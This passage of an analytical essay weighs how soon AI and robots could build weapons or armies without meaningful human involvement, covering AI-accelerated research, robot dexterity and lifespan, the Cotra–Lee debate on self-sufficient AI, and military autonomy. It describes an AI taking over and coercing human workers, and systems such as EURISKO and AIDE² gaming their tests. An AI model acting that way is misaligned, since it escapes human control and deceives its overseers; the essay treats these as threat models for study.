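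METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and had access to unpublished data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Before the study was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. The underlying index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain.

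Anthropic's researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant while this happened, so rapid acceleration can occur while humans stay involved. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it thought Anthropic had overlooked this possibility in an earlier risk report.

OpenAI uses the term "automated research intern" for its own agents, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI. The company defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. OpenAI also publishes an index of self-improvement, on which its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 57.9 per cent. The score is hard to interpret because the company has not released the full set of tasks or their weights.

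An independent test produced less favourable results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) note that AI can already do software engineering for AI research and optimise a measure that someone has defined, but they see an obvious gap in its ability to carry out a whole research project. In their test, AI agents had to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain.

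AI does much better when the task is narrower. gentic.news, summarising Anthropic's data, reports that Claude agents in a safety project closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. It also reports that Anthropic compared the next steps chosen by models and humans in research sessions, and that the best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. People were still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

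AI has taken over much of the design work and many of the experiments in the field that suits it best, and it is starting to help with judgement. Producing original ideas is still difficult for it. According to Huxiu, people or other outside systems have always supplied the goals and the tests. The survey describes AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements to itself, but nobody has shown that the improved version was better at finding further improvements.

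### Why weapons are slower than software

None of this applies immediately to armed robots. A program with enough chips can try thousands of training methods, but a robot has to cope with mud, vibration, cold batteries and an enemy who jams its radio. A simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought to include, so at some point people have to build a prototype, test it outdoors and find out why it fails.

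How much this slows a project down follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Let p be the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and s the factor by which it does so. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes 90 per cent of a software project 50 times faster, the whole project goes about 8.5 times faster. But if a weapons project spends two thirds of its time building and testing prototypes, and AI makes only the other third 50 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times faster. Even instant design would not raise that above 1.5. Anthropic has run into the same limit in software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint there once Claude was writing most of the code.

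Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, makes a similar point about self-improving AI in UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. He says that systems have improved themselves through feedback for decades, but that making one that develops its own hardware and tests its results in real-world conditions is far harder.

There are early signs that AI can do some of this work with less human involvement. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a later survey, reports OpenAI's claim that AI improved a chip design by up to about 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. It also describes a system called JARVIS that went through a full cycle of designing and testing an electronic filter by itself. A filter is much simpler than a combat robot, which has thousands of parts and has to work under fire. Even in software, checking accounts for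 75 to 94 per cent of the cost of self-improvement, according to one analysis in the survey.

The share of time spent on physical testing varies widely between weapons. A new fighter aircraft needs years of test flights, while a team working on a small drone can print a frame and test it the same day. Faster design would therefore shorten the drone project much more. AI might also reduce the number of prototypes needed. Robots could take over the physical work, which is a question about labour and factories.

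### Cheaper expertise and smaller teams

AI could matter for weapons well before it can invent them alone. Building a weapon takes expertise, materials and industrial plant, and AI mainly makes the expertise cheaper. If AI cut the cost of expertise by 90 per cent, a weapon would become 72 per cent cheaper if expertise made up 80 per cent of its cost, but only 9 per cent cheaper if expertise made up 10 per cent. Nuclear weapons are nearer the 10 per cent case, because enriching uranium takes large plants however skilled the designers are. Drones are nearer the 80 per cent case, since better navigation software could make a cheap airframe far more dangerous by letting it find moving targets despite jamming.

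People who worry about cheap weapons often point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It had plenty of money, but its attempts at biological weapons failed because its members did not understand what they were working with. AI could supply some of that understanding. The skills it would need are often the same ones used in medicine or engineering, so a developer might create them unintentionally, and they would spread as the cost of training AI fell. The cult's failures also show that making such weapons takes practical skill and reliable equipment, which a written explanation does not provide.

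This argument weakens the safeguard that human involvement is supposed to provide, although it doesn't directly challenge the premise that invention needs humans, since it assumes that people choose to make the weapons. If five people and an AI system can design a weapon that used to take 500 engineers, far fewer people are in a position to object, resign or talk to a journalist. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, one future that Anthropic considers likely is that people continue to set the direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more.

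### Approving a design that nobody understands

Suppose an AI system designs a new combat robot, and a procurement official has to approve it. The design file runs to thousands of pages, AI also wrote the summary, and no engineer on her staff can explain why the control software works. If she signs, a human has taken part in the invention, as the premise requires, but she might not have been able to catch a bad design.

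Software companies already face a mild version of her problem. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing a company filing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If reviewing an engineer's daily output took ten minutes in 2024, reviewing it with the same care would now take seven and a half hours. An internal Anthropic study found that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report.

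People still slow these systems down, which is evidence that their involvement is more than a formality. The same study found that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. At Google, AI writes over 75 per cent of production code, but Huxiu reports that only 11.9 per cent of proposed changes go through with very little human interaction. These delays also give companies a reason to approve agents' work faster or to let other programs check it. Anthropic already uses programs for some of this checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any one time, and that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which people see about 50.

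However, an official can judge a design without understanding it. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. The same approach could work for weapons if people independent of the designer set the tests, have time to run them and can reject what fails. Human approval would then be effective even though nobody could explain the control software line by line.

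But a test catches only the faults its writers anticipated, and automated designers are good at finding the gaps. Huxiu describes EURISKO, a 1981 program that learned to get credit for work it had not done by adding itself to the list of discoverers. AIDE² also found ways to score well without doing what the tests were supposed to measure. Hidden tests made this rarer but did not stop it. The survey recommends keeping the tests, and the power to change them, out of the tested system's reach. This is feasible as long as people can still write hard enough tests.

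Without tests of that kind, the official has what Barak and Edelman called an "AI CEO", which follows a strategy that has no short explanation, so people can only trust it blindly. They contrasted it with an "AI advisor", which explains how each proposal would improve something people can measure and leaves the decision to them. Barak and Edelman thought it unlikely that a sensible company board would trust an AI CEO blindly. A defence ministry has the same reasons to refuse, but if it rejects every design that its engineers cannot explain, it may have to fight an enemy that accepted such designs.

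## How long machines will need human labour

An official who refuses to approve a robot she doesn't understand stops only that design, whereas workers could stop all robots by refusing to build or maintain them, provided that machines can't do the workers' jobs. At present they can't, and people still mine the metals, run the power stations and replace worn parts. How long robots will need human labour depends on how capable they become, how many there are and how long each one works before it breaks.

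### What self-sufficiency requires

In a January 2026 post, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep copying itself after every human had died, as a milestone. She considers it more useful to forecast than "artificial general intelligence", which she finds too vague. The AI systems would first have to keep the power on. Robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips.

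The AI systems could first grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need more chips. Robots would then have to extract very pure quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into them with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, the systems would also have to replace materials that ran short, cope with their own pollution and protect their equipment from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science as well as labour.

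AI might become able to run all of these plants before it replaces the people who run them. If everyone died in between, the AI systems might lose power before they could build the robots they needed. Cotra expects this gap to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining people could be replaced.

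### Ruling people who still do the work

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon stop running. It would not need to be self-sufficient to hold power over living people, however. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while humans still did essential physical work.

Human rulers have always depended on others to grow their food and forge their weapons. The farmers and smiths usually could not use this dependence to remove them, because anyone who stopped work alone would be punished. An AI could likewise rely on workers' difficulty in acting together. As Cotra points out, it could also manipulate or coerce people into building the equipment that would later replace them.

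The need for human labour protects people less than it seems to. A hostile AI that needs workers has a strong reason to keep many people alive, but this need gives people control only if enough of them realise what is happening and stop work together. The number of people an AI needs therefore matters as much as whether it needs any.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

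Lee's forecast comes largely from robots he has reported on. Six years earlier he had visited a university campus to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry people's lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he can't name any hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects that they needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that they needed people to maintain them, and that the profits were thin. Waymo's driverless taxis now work, but he expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless. For humanoid robots he allows another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or more affordable copies, and he doesn't think anybody has the prototype.

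Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She also takes seriously the nanotechnology route, which would need few humanoid robots. Lee thinks that could take decades. Part of Cotra's forecast rests on this route, so slow progress in humanoid robots would lower her estimate but wouldn't refute the forecast.

### Hands and touch

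Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI that controls them, in which case better AI could make existing bodies useful quite quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes exactly the right amount of force.

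The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes the most detailed case against robot hands in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He objects to companies such as Tesla and Figure training their humanoids on videos of people doing manual tasks. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record each of them and which features to preserve. Nobody has a comparable technology for touch. A video of a hand shows where the fingers go but not the forces the person feels, so a system that learns from video is missing much of the information that guides the movement.

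A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. To show what they do, Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

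Brooks adds that engineers have been building hands with jointed fingers for decades, but none has been strong and durable enough for industrial use. Factories mostly use two-fingered grippers and suction cups. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks has a stake in the answer because he sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he mentions that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over. But he has also spent longer building humanoids than most of the people he criticises.

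Several readers replied to Brooks in the comments. One pointed out that robots could use other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound, in place of human touch. Brooks did not dispute this, since he was criticising training with ordinary cameras alone. Another mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity falls far short of what factory work or nursing requires. A third recalled that sceptics had wrongly said machines could never master language from text alone, but noted that the internet had supplied the text, while nobody has a comparable amount of dexterity data.

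Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, offers a better reply in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. People have also handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. If a good enough mind can do skilled work with poor hands, better AI could make up for much of what robot hands lack. People could also redesign tools so that robots need less dexterity, for instance by mounting a drill directly on a robot's arm.

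This weakens Brooks's case, though the amputee still has a human brain, and an arm and shoulder that feel the load. Johansson's films fit Binder's view rather well, since the woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match. A person might work 1,800 hours a year and a robot 7,300, if it runs for 20 hours every day. A robot working at a quarter of a person's speed would therefore do about as much in a year. Brooks would answer that current methods will not teach robots to do the tasks even slowly.

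He also warns that full-sized walking robots are dangerous to stand near, because doubling a humanoid's height means it needs about eight times as much energy to keep its balance, and its legs can swing out violently when it falls. This is a serious obstacle to using them in homes and hospitals, but it hardly matters in a factory without people and matters even less in an army.

### How long a robot lasts

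A robot with perfect hands would still be little use if it kept breaking. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A robot would not pay for itself if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out.

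Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The robot would have to last at least that long. Leaving aside electricity and repairs, it costs about $180 per hour of work if it lasts a week, $3.40 if it lasts a year and 70 cents if it lasts five years. Lee's doubt and Binder's optimism are compatible because they assume different service lives.

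Lee accepts that reliability and numbers can partly make up for poor quality. Cheap robots that never broke could do a great deal with clumsy hands if people fitted machines with bigger knobs. An AI that needed only a thousand bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns by replacing the broken robots. If it needed millions, frequent breakdowns would be ruinous, because much of the robots' work would go into making and repairing robots.

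### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from developing a certain fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that it isn't written down, so an AI that had read every manual would still lack it.

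Cotra answers that AI systems may gain this knowledge on the job before any crisis, because companies will profit from training them to do the work. She adds that they may instead become so good at learning that they can work it out from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first and then better.

Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace the remaining staff in chip factories. He supposes that chip makers have already automated most routine work, so replacing these workers would save their wages without necessarily making the factory faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained people holds back new plants elsewhere. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he wondered whether the difficulty of passing on tacit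 knowledge was the obstacle to building them.

This seems to favour Cotra on chip factories. If know-how is scarce, companies have good reason to record it and train AI on it, whether or not they want to dismiss anyone. Her second answer is weaker, since a wafer spends months in production before anyone can test the finished chips, and an AI learning by trial and error would have to wait as long as a human would. The incentive is also weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked who would bother to automate the thousands of obscure parts and materials that chip factories depend on. Cotra's answer was general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical tasks. She expects AI to spread through physical work as it did through mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, and later a single kind of model learned to code, write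 essays and answer questions at about the same time.

### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies in most workplaces to automate 95 or 99 per cent of a job, hire somebody for the rest and expand production. A simple robot bolted to the floor can often do 90 per cent of a task more cheaply and reliably than a humanoid, provided that a person sets the box of parts down next to it. On this view, production could depend on both people and machines for a long time, even while robotics advances quickly.

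How many people that leaves is a matter of guesswork. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of humans are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not dispute it. Take 30 million as an illustration:

| Share of the work that machines do | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 1.5 million |
| 99 per cent | 300,000 |
| 99.9 per cent | 30,000 |
| 99.99 per cent | 3,000 |

Cotra thinks it plausible that millions of robots could one day need only thousands of human helpers. The helpers might be unskilled, wearing cameras and earpieces through which an AI told them what to do. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace people altogether, if the people put up with it. But he thinks it would take far more than thousands of people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining tasks, such as dealing with a stuck machine at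 a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole, are scattered around the world and need someone on site.

The table supports Lee's view on timing, because going from handling 99 per cent of cases correctly to 99.99 per cent may be most of the work. Lee recalls that Waymo's software had reached 99 per cent ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99.

Binder considers the same leftover tasks a minor obstacle. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. That is a good argument about economic growth with willing workers, but if an AI were trying to become independent of humanity, every job it could not automate would leave it relying on someone who might refuse. Cotra worries most about the stage when the number of people needed has fallen to thousands or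 hundreds, since a few coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, examine how fast machines could multiply once they no longer needed human hands. They describe three stages:

1. AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives each of them advice in real time and coordinates whole factories. Better workers (a factor of 2), better organisation (3) and office staff moving into manual jobs (2) together raise physical output about tenfold.
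2. Robots replace the workers. Factories full of different machines make the parts for more factories and more machines, so the whole system can copy itself, although no single robot can.
3. Microscopic machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

People would do more physical work than ever during the stage of AI-directed labour, and the second premise would hold. But they would be following instructions, and their involvement would be effective only in that they could stop working.

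Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first robots that build robots would double in number in about a year, although in one place they say "a few years". Their first calculation uses American manufacturing, which produces in a year roughly half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into new factories, doubling them would take about two years, and good management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. Their second calculation uses a humanoid robot that works day and night at twice the average pace, doing work worth about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would earn that back in five months. The need to build new factories, and to build them quickly, lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human staff bring it back to about one.

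Growth would then accelerate as production became cheaper. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but the doubling time might eventually shrink to days or weeks. This guess is based on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so brains and bodies can in principle multiply that fast.

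Binder reaches a similar figure with a more careful method. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to work out how fast the economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers and reinvest everything. Output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction takes a realistic time. If only half is reinvested, output doubles every 20 months. Growth would be slower starting from today's economy, which has few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double.

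All these figures assume that AI can already operate robots about as well as people use their own bodies, and that raw materials will not run short. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough note and admit that some kinds of equipment might slow everything else down. The figures therefore describe what could happen after the dispute between Cotra and Lee is over, but give little indication of when that will be. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

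### What humanoid robots do now

Companies shipped nearly 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, about six times as many as the year before, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tarre (2026), *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*. Output has since risen sharply, but the exact increase is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 claimed by a Chinese industry alliance for Chinese manufacturers alone. IDC counted about 25,000, according to Yeniçağ's Turkish report *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026).

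The firms disagree even about single manufacturers. IDC reports 5,000 robots for the Chinese company Unitree in those six months, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 7,000. The firms may define "humanoid" differently.

Prices are just as hard to establish. Yeniçağ reports that the average fell from $37,000 to $29,600. But IDC's totals for all of 2025, about $440 million for nearly 18,000 robots, come to only $24,400 each, so the average probably depends heavily on which models sell. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs around $13,500, according to Binder, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus.

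Robots that greet, guide or serve the public, rather than those used in manufacturing, account for most of the recent growth in humanoid shipments. More than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and over 38,000 in the year so far, according to Counterpoint data in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, expects to have about 1,000 service robots in one chain of Chinese theme parks by the end of the year. Some humanoids load machines and assemble parts, and others work in pharmacies every day, but Counterpoint describes factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage. It expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

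TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports a more favourable estimate from Smart Analytics Global, that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year. But "commercial" can include a robot at a reception desk, so the two accounts may not differ much. Some of the Chinese demand comes from government "robot schools", which buy humanoids to train AI on them. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September, and quotes industry insiders warning that mass production is not the same as commercial success.

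Cotra and Lee both said in their debate that the number of humanoids was worth watching. Lee said that a rapid rise, even in mediocre robots, would be a sign that he was wrong. The rise in 2026 counts against him by that test. But he also wanted to see the robots become cheap and easy to repair, and none of these sources reports how long a humanoid runs between breakdowns. Sales to theme parks also don't show that Brooks was wrong about dexterity, because a robot needs very little of it to wave at visitors.

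### Ten years of doubling

Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoids in one year, a round number that Cotra and Lee also used, and that output doubles every year. After t years, annual output is

10,000 × 2^t

and the total built so far is 10,000 × (2^(t+1) − 1). The number still working depends on how long each one lasts.

| | Built that year | Built in all | Working, if each lasts 1 year | Working, if each lasts 5 years |
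|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Year 5 | 320,000 | 630,000 | 320,000 | 620,000 |
| Year 10 | 10.2 million | 20.5 million | 10.2 million | 19.8 million |
| Year 15, if output stays level after year 10 | 10.2 million | 71.7 million | 10.2 million | 51.2 million |

While output is doubling, a longer service life adds only modestly to the number of working robots, because most of them are new. It matters much more once growth stops. Steady production of 10 million robots a year sustains 10 million working robots if each lasts one year and 50 million if each lasts five, which illustrates Lee's point about repair.

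Actual production is already ahead of this example. If about 60,000 humanoids ship in 2026, as Smart Analytics Global expects, yearly doubling would bring output to 10 million a year around 2034. Forecasters don't expect growth quite that fast. Doubling would give 960,000 a year by 2030, but in April 2026 IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* predicted just over 510,000, which IDC has since raised to 750,000. No forecast beyond 2030 has much authority. Factories could probably make 10 million a year, since that is still far fewer than the number of cars the world makes. But customers won't want that many unless the robots can do more than simple tasks such as greeting visitors.

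Between 10 and 50 million robots is about the same as the tens of millions of people who, on Cotra's guess, keep today's AI running. A robot working at human speed for 20 hours a day would do the work of about four people, so even 10 million robots might supply enough hours of labour. But they would also need the skills of miners, electricians and chip engineers, and would have to be where the work is. They would also have to maintain and replace one another, which is labour that today's AI doesn't require. By the mid-2030s there would probably be far more AI to sustain, with more data centres and power plants, so it would need more workers unless automation had reduced that need faster.

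## Why armed forces hand tasks to machines, and how far they have gone

An AI that built an army against people's wishes would have to find all this labour itself, but a defence ministry already has it, since plenty of people will build and repair machines that fight on their side. How soon a robot army could exist therefore depends more on how much of a soldier's work governments want machines to do than on whether robots can look after themselves. The fourth premise of the argument from human involvement is that people would not knowingly give up control of such a force. If so, their reluctance should show in what armed forces buy and use.

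### Jamming, cost and the shortage of soldiers

A remotely piloted attack drone needs a radio link to its pilot, who steers by the video from its camera. Enemy forces try to jam the link, and a drone that loses it shortly before impact usually misses. A drone that can recognise the target its pilot has picked and steer itself the rest of the way doesn't need the link for that final stretch. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, drawing on a CSIS report, puts the hit rate at 10 to 20 per cent without such guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. At those rates, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from five to ten.

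The saving is large even if the guidance is expensive. If a drone costs $500 and has a 15 per cent hit rate without guidance, each hit costs about $3,300. If guidance adds $300 and raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, each hit costs about $1,070, which gives commanders a reason to want it even if they have no enthusiasm for AI.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some uncrewed fighters and bombers cost 10 to 100 times less than the crewed aircraft they could replace. Kratos, which makes a drone called the Valkyrie to fly alongside crewed fighters, has claimed it could build several hundred a year for $2 million to $5 million each. Military aircraft often end up costing more than their manufacturers estimate, but even at twice the price, an air force could afford to lose Valkyries on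 missions where it would not risk a pilot.

Armies are also short of people. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, expect shrinking working-age populations to push Russia and China towards military AI. Remote control does little to help, because each drone still needs a pilot. The Russian magazine Expert notes that the more drones one operator handles, the more often he has to leave a decision to the software on board. Every ten minutes, an operator can give 30 seconds of attention to each of 20 drones, but only six seconds to each of 100.

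### When fewer soldiers die

Governments also want fewer of their own soldiers to die. In April 2026 President Zelensky told his defence ministry and general staff to supply the army with at least 50,000 ground robots that year. "This is about saving lives," he said (Kizilov, 2026, *Zelenskyy orders supply of 50,000 ground robotic systems to military in 2026*). That aim is hard to object to when a country is defending itself, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues are concerned about how the prospect of losing fewer soldiers affects a country that is considering an attack.

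They assume, in the weapons' favour, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. Even so, a government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people, so voters have less reason to oppose the war. That makes it easier to invade a much weaker country. It also makes small clashes between equals more likely, and some of those could grow. The effect doesn't require superhuman AI, and better machines make it worse by reducing the attacker's losses further.

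Safer wars can therefore kill more soldiers in total if they become more frequent. If machines cut a country's losses in each war by 60 per cent but made wars three times as frequent, its total losses would rise by 20 per cent, not counting deaths on the other side.

Nobody knows whether machines would make wars much more frequent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that dominance in a new military technology can increase small conflicts and terrorism. This evidence is indirect, because it doesn't show that voters tolerate wars more readily when machines fight them. Fear of retaliation and lost trade also restrains governments, and robots don't remove it. But leaders hesitate partly because their own soldiers would die, and machines clearly reduce those deaths. For this reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to keep a significant number of people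 on the battlefield, though this policy is difficult to defend to those people's families.

### Speed and the "battlefield singularity"

Military planners often describe combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster can act again before its enemy has responded. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that calls for urgent attention to autonomous weapons, accepts that AI offers an advantage here because it processes information faster than any human team.

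The oldest example is air defence. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that some countries have had air defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. A US warship's crew can switch it on when several missiles may arrive from different directions, and the system then detects them and shoots them down by itself. Armed forces have seldom used these modes in combat, but they accepted long ago that a person would be too slow for this narrow task.

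Scharre expects the area to widen. He imagines swarms of thousands of drones on each side of a front, reacting to each other and finding new targets as they move. Some Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which fighting becomes too fast for people to control. People might still have a role like that of a football coach, who can change the tactics but can't play the ball.

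Scharre thinks the important change is in command rather than in the drones themselves. Armies have squads, platoons and battalions because one commander can't give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software might coordinate 10,000 drones directly, so that they attack from many directions at once. Ten thousand autonomous drones that each looked for a target alone would be much less effective.

Scharre thinks this might take several decades. Automation comes in small steps, as it did in cars, where cruise control and automatic braking arrived long before driverless taxis. Armed forces are also cautious about new ways of fighting because they can't be sure what works until they fight a war. The drones in Ukraine are mostly under remote control and don't cooperate with each other. One expert also mentions other obstacles to swarms, including overloaded radio channels and the amount of computing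 power each drone has to carry. By Scharre's reasoning, though, a long war fought with drones would teach armies much faster than peacetime exercises, so this could happen sooner than he estimates.

Scharre thinks armed forces can choose where to use autonomy, even as the technology improves. The US officers he talks to value human judgement because machines make mistakes and nobody knows in advance what an enemy will do. A soldier can follow a vague order, such as to defend himself without starting a war. Scharre doubts that AI would understand what is at stake in such an order, and he fears that machines reacting to each other could escalate a crisis. He expects strong pressure to remove people from some kinds of fighting, but sees good reasons to keep them in charge of the war as a whole.

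### The case for letting AI decide

Hill and Gerras think armies would fail to keep people in charge of fast decisions even if they sincerely tried. In a future war, sensors and autonomous machines would generate more decisions than people could make. Recommendations would queue up and be out of date by the time somebody reached them. Officers would improvise, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without checking, or changing the settings so that more went through automatically. The AI would then be making the decisions, even though people still signed off on them.

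If a system recommends 60 strikes an hour and a careful check takes five minutes, one officer can check only 12 an hour, and the backlog grows by 48 every hour. The army could assign five officers to the job, accept fewer strikes, or let the one officer spend a minute on each. One-minute checks would keep up with the recommendations but would be worthless, and the army could adopt them without anyone admitting this.

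Israel's war in Gaza may have provided a real case. The news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence personnel, reported in 2024 that an AI system called Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation before authorising a strike. Expert recounts the report and adds that the Israeli army disputed it, describing Lavender as merely a database for cross-checking intelligence. Hill and Gerras quote one officer as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If this testimony is accurate, the officers formally approved the strikes but had little effective involvement in the decisions.

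However, the case supports Hill and Gerras less well than it seems to. The officer was checking a list of suspects, and nothing the enemy was doing forced him to decide in 20 seconds, as a missile approaching a ship might have. His commanders could have assigned more people to the checks or ordered fewer strikes, but by this account they preferred speed. Removing the officer would have made it clearer who was deciding, but would not have improved the decisions.

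Hill and Gerras propose that the United States develop "empowered military AI", which would make lethal decisions independently, and test it rigorously against human experts in simulated battles. They reach this conclusion reluctantly and want arms control to develop alongside the weapons. Tests are a better basis for the decision than faith in human superiority, though a real enemy will look for whatever the simulation left out.

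The case for automation also depends on which decisions the machine would take over. Military Strategy Magazine, citing experiments at the same War College, doubts that language models are ready to plan campaigns or take over the work of a commander's staff in the near term. The argument from speed is convincing for missile defence and may become so for drone swarms. It is much weaker for choosing a campaign's objectives, because commanders usually have hours or days to think.

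### Fear of a rival

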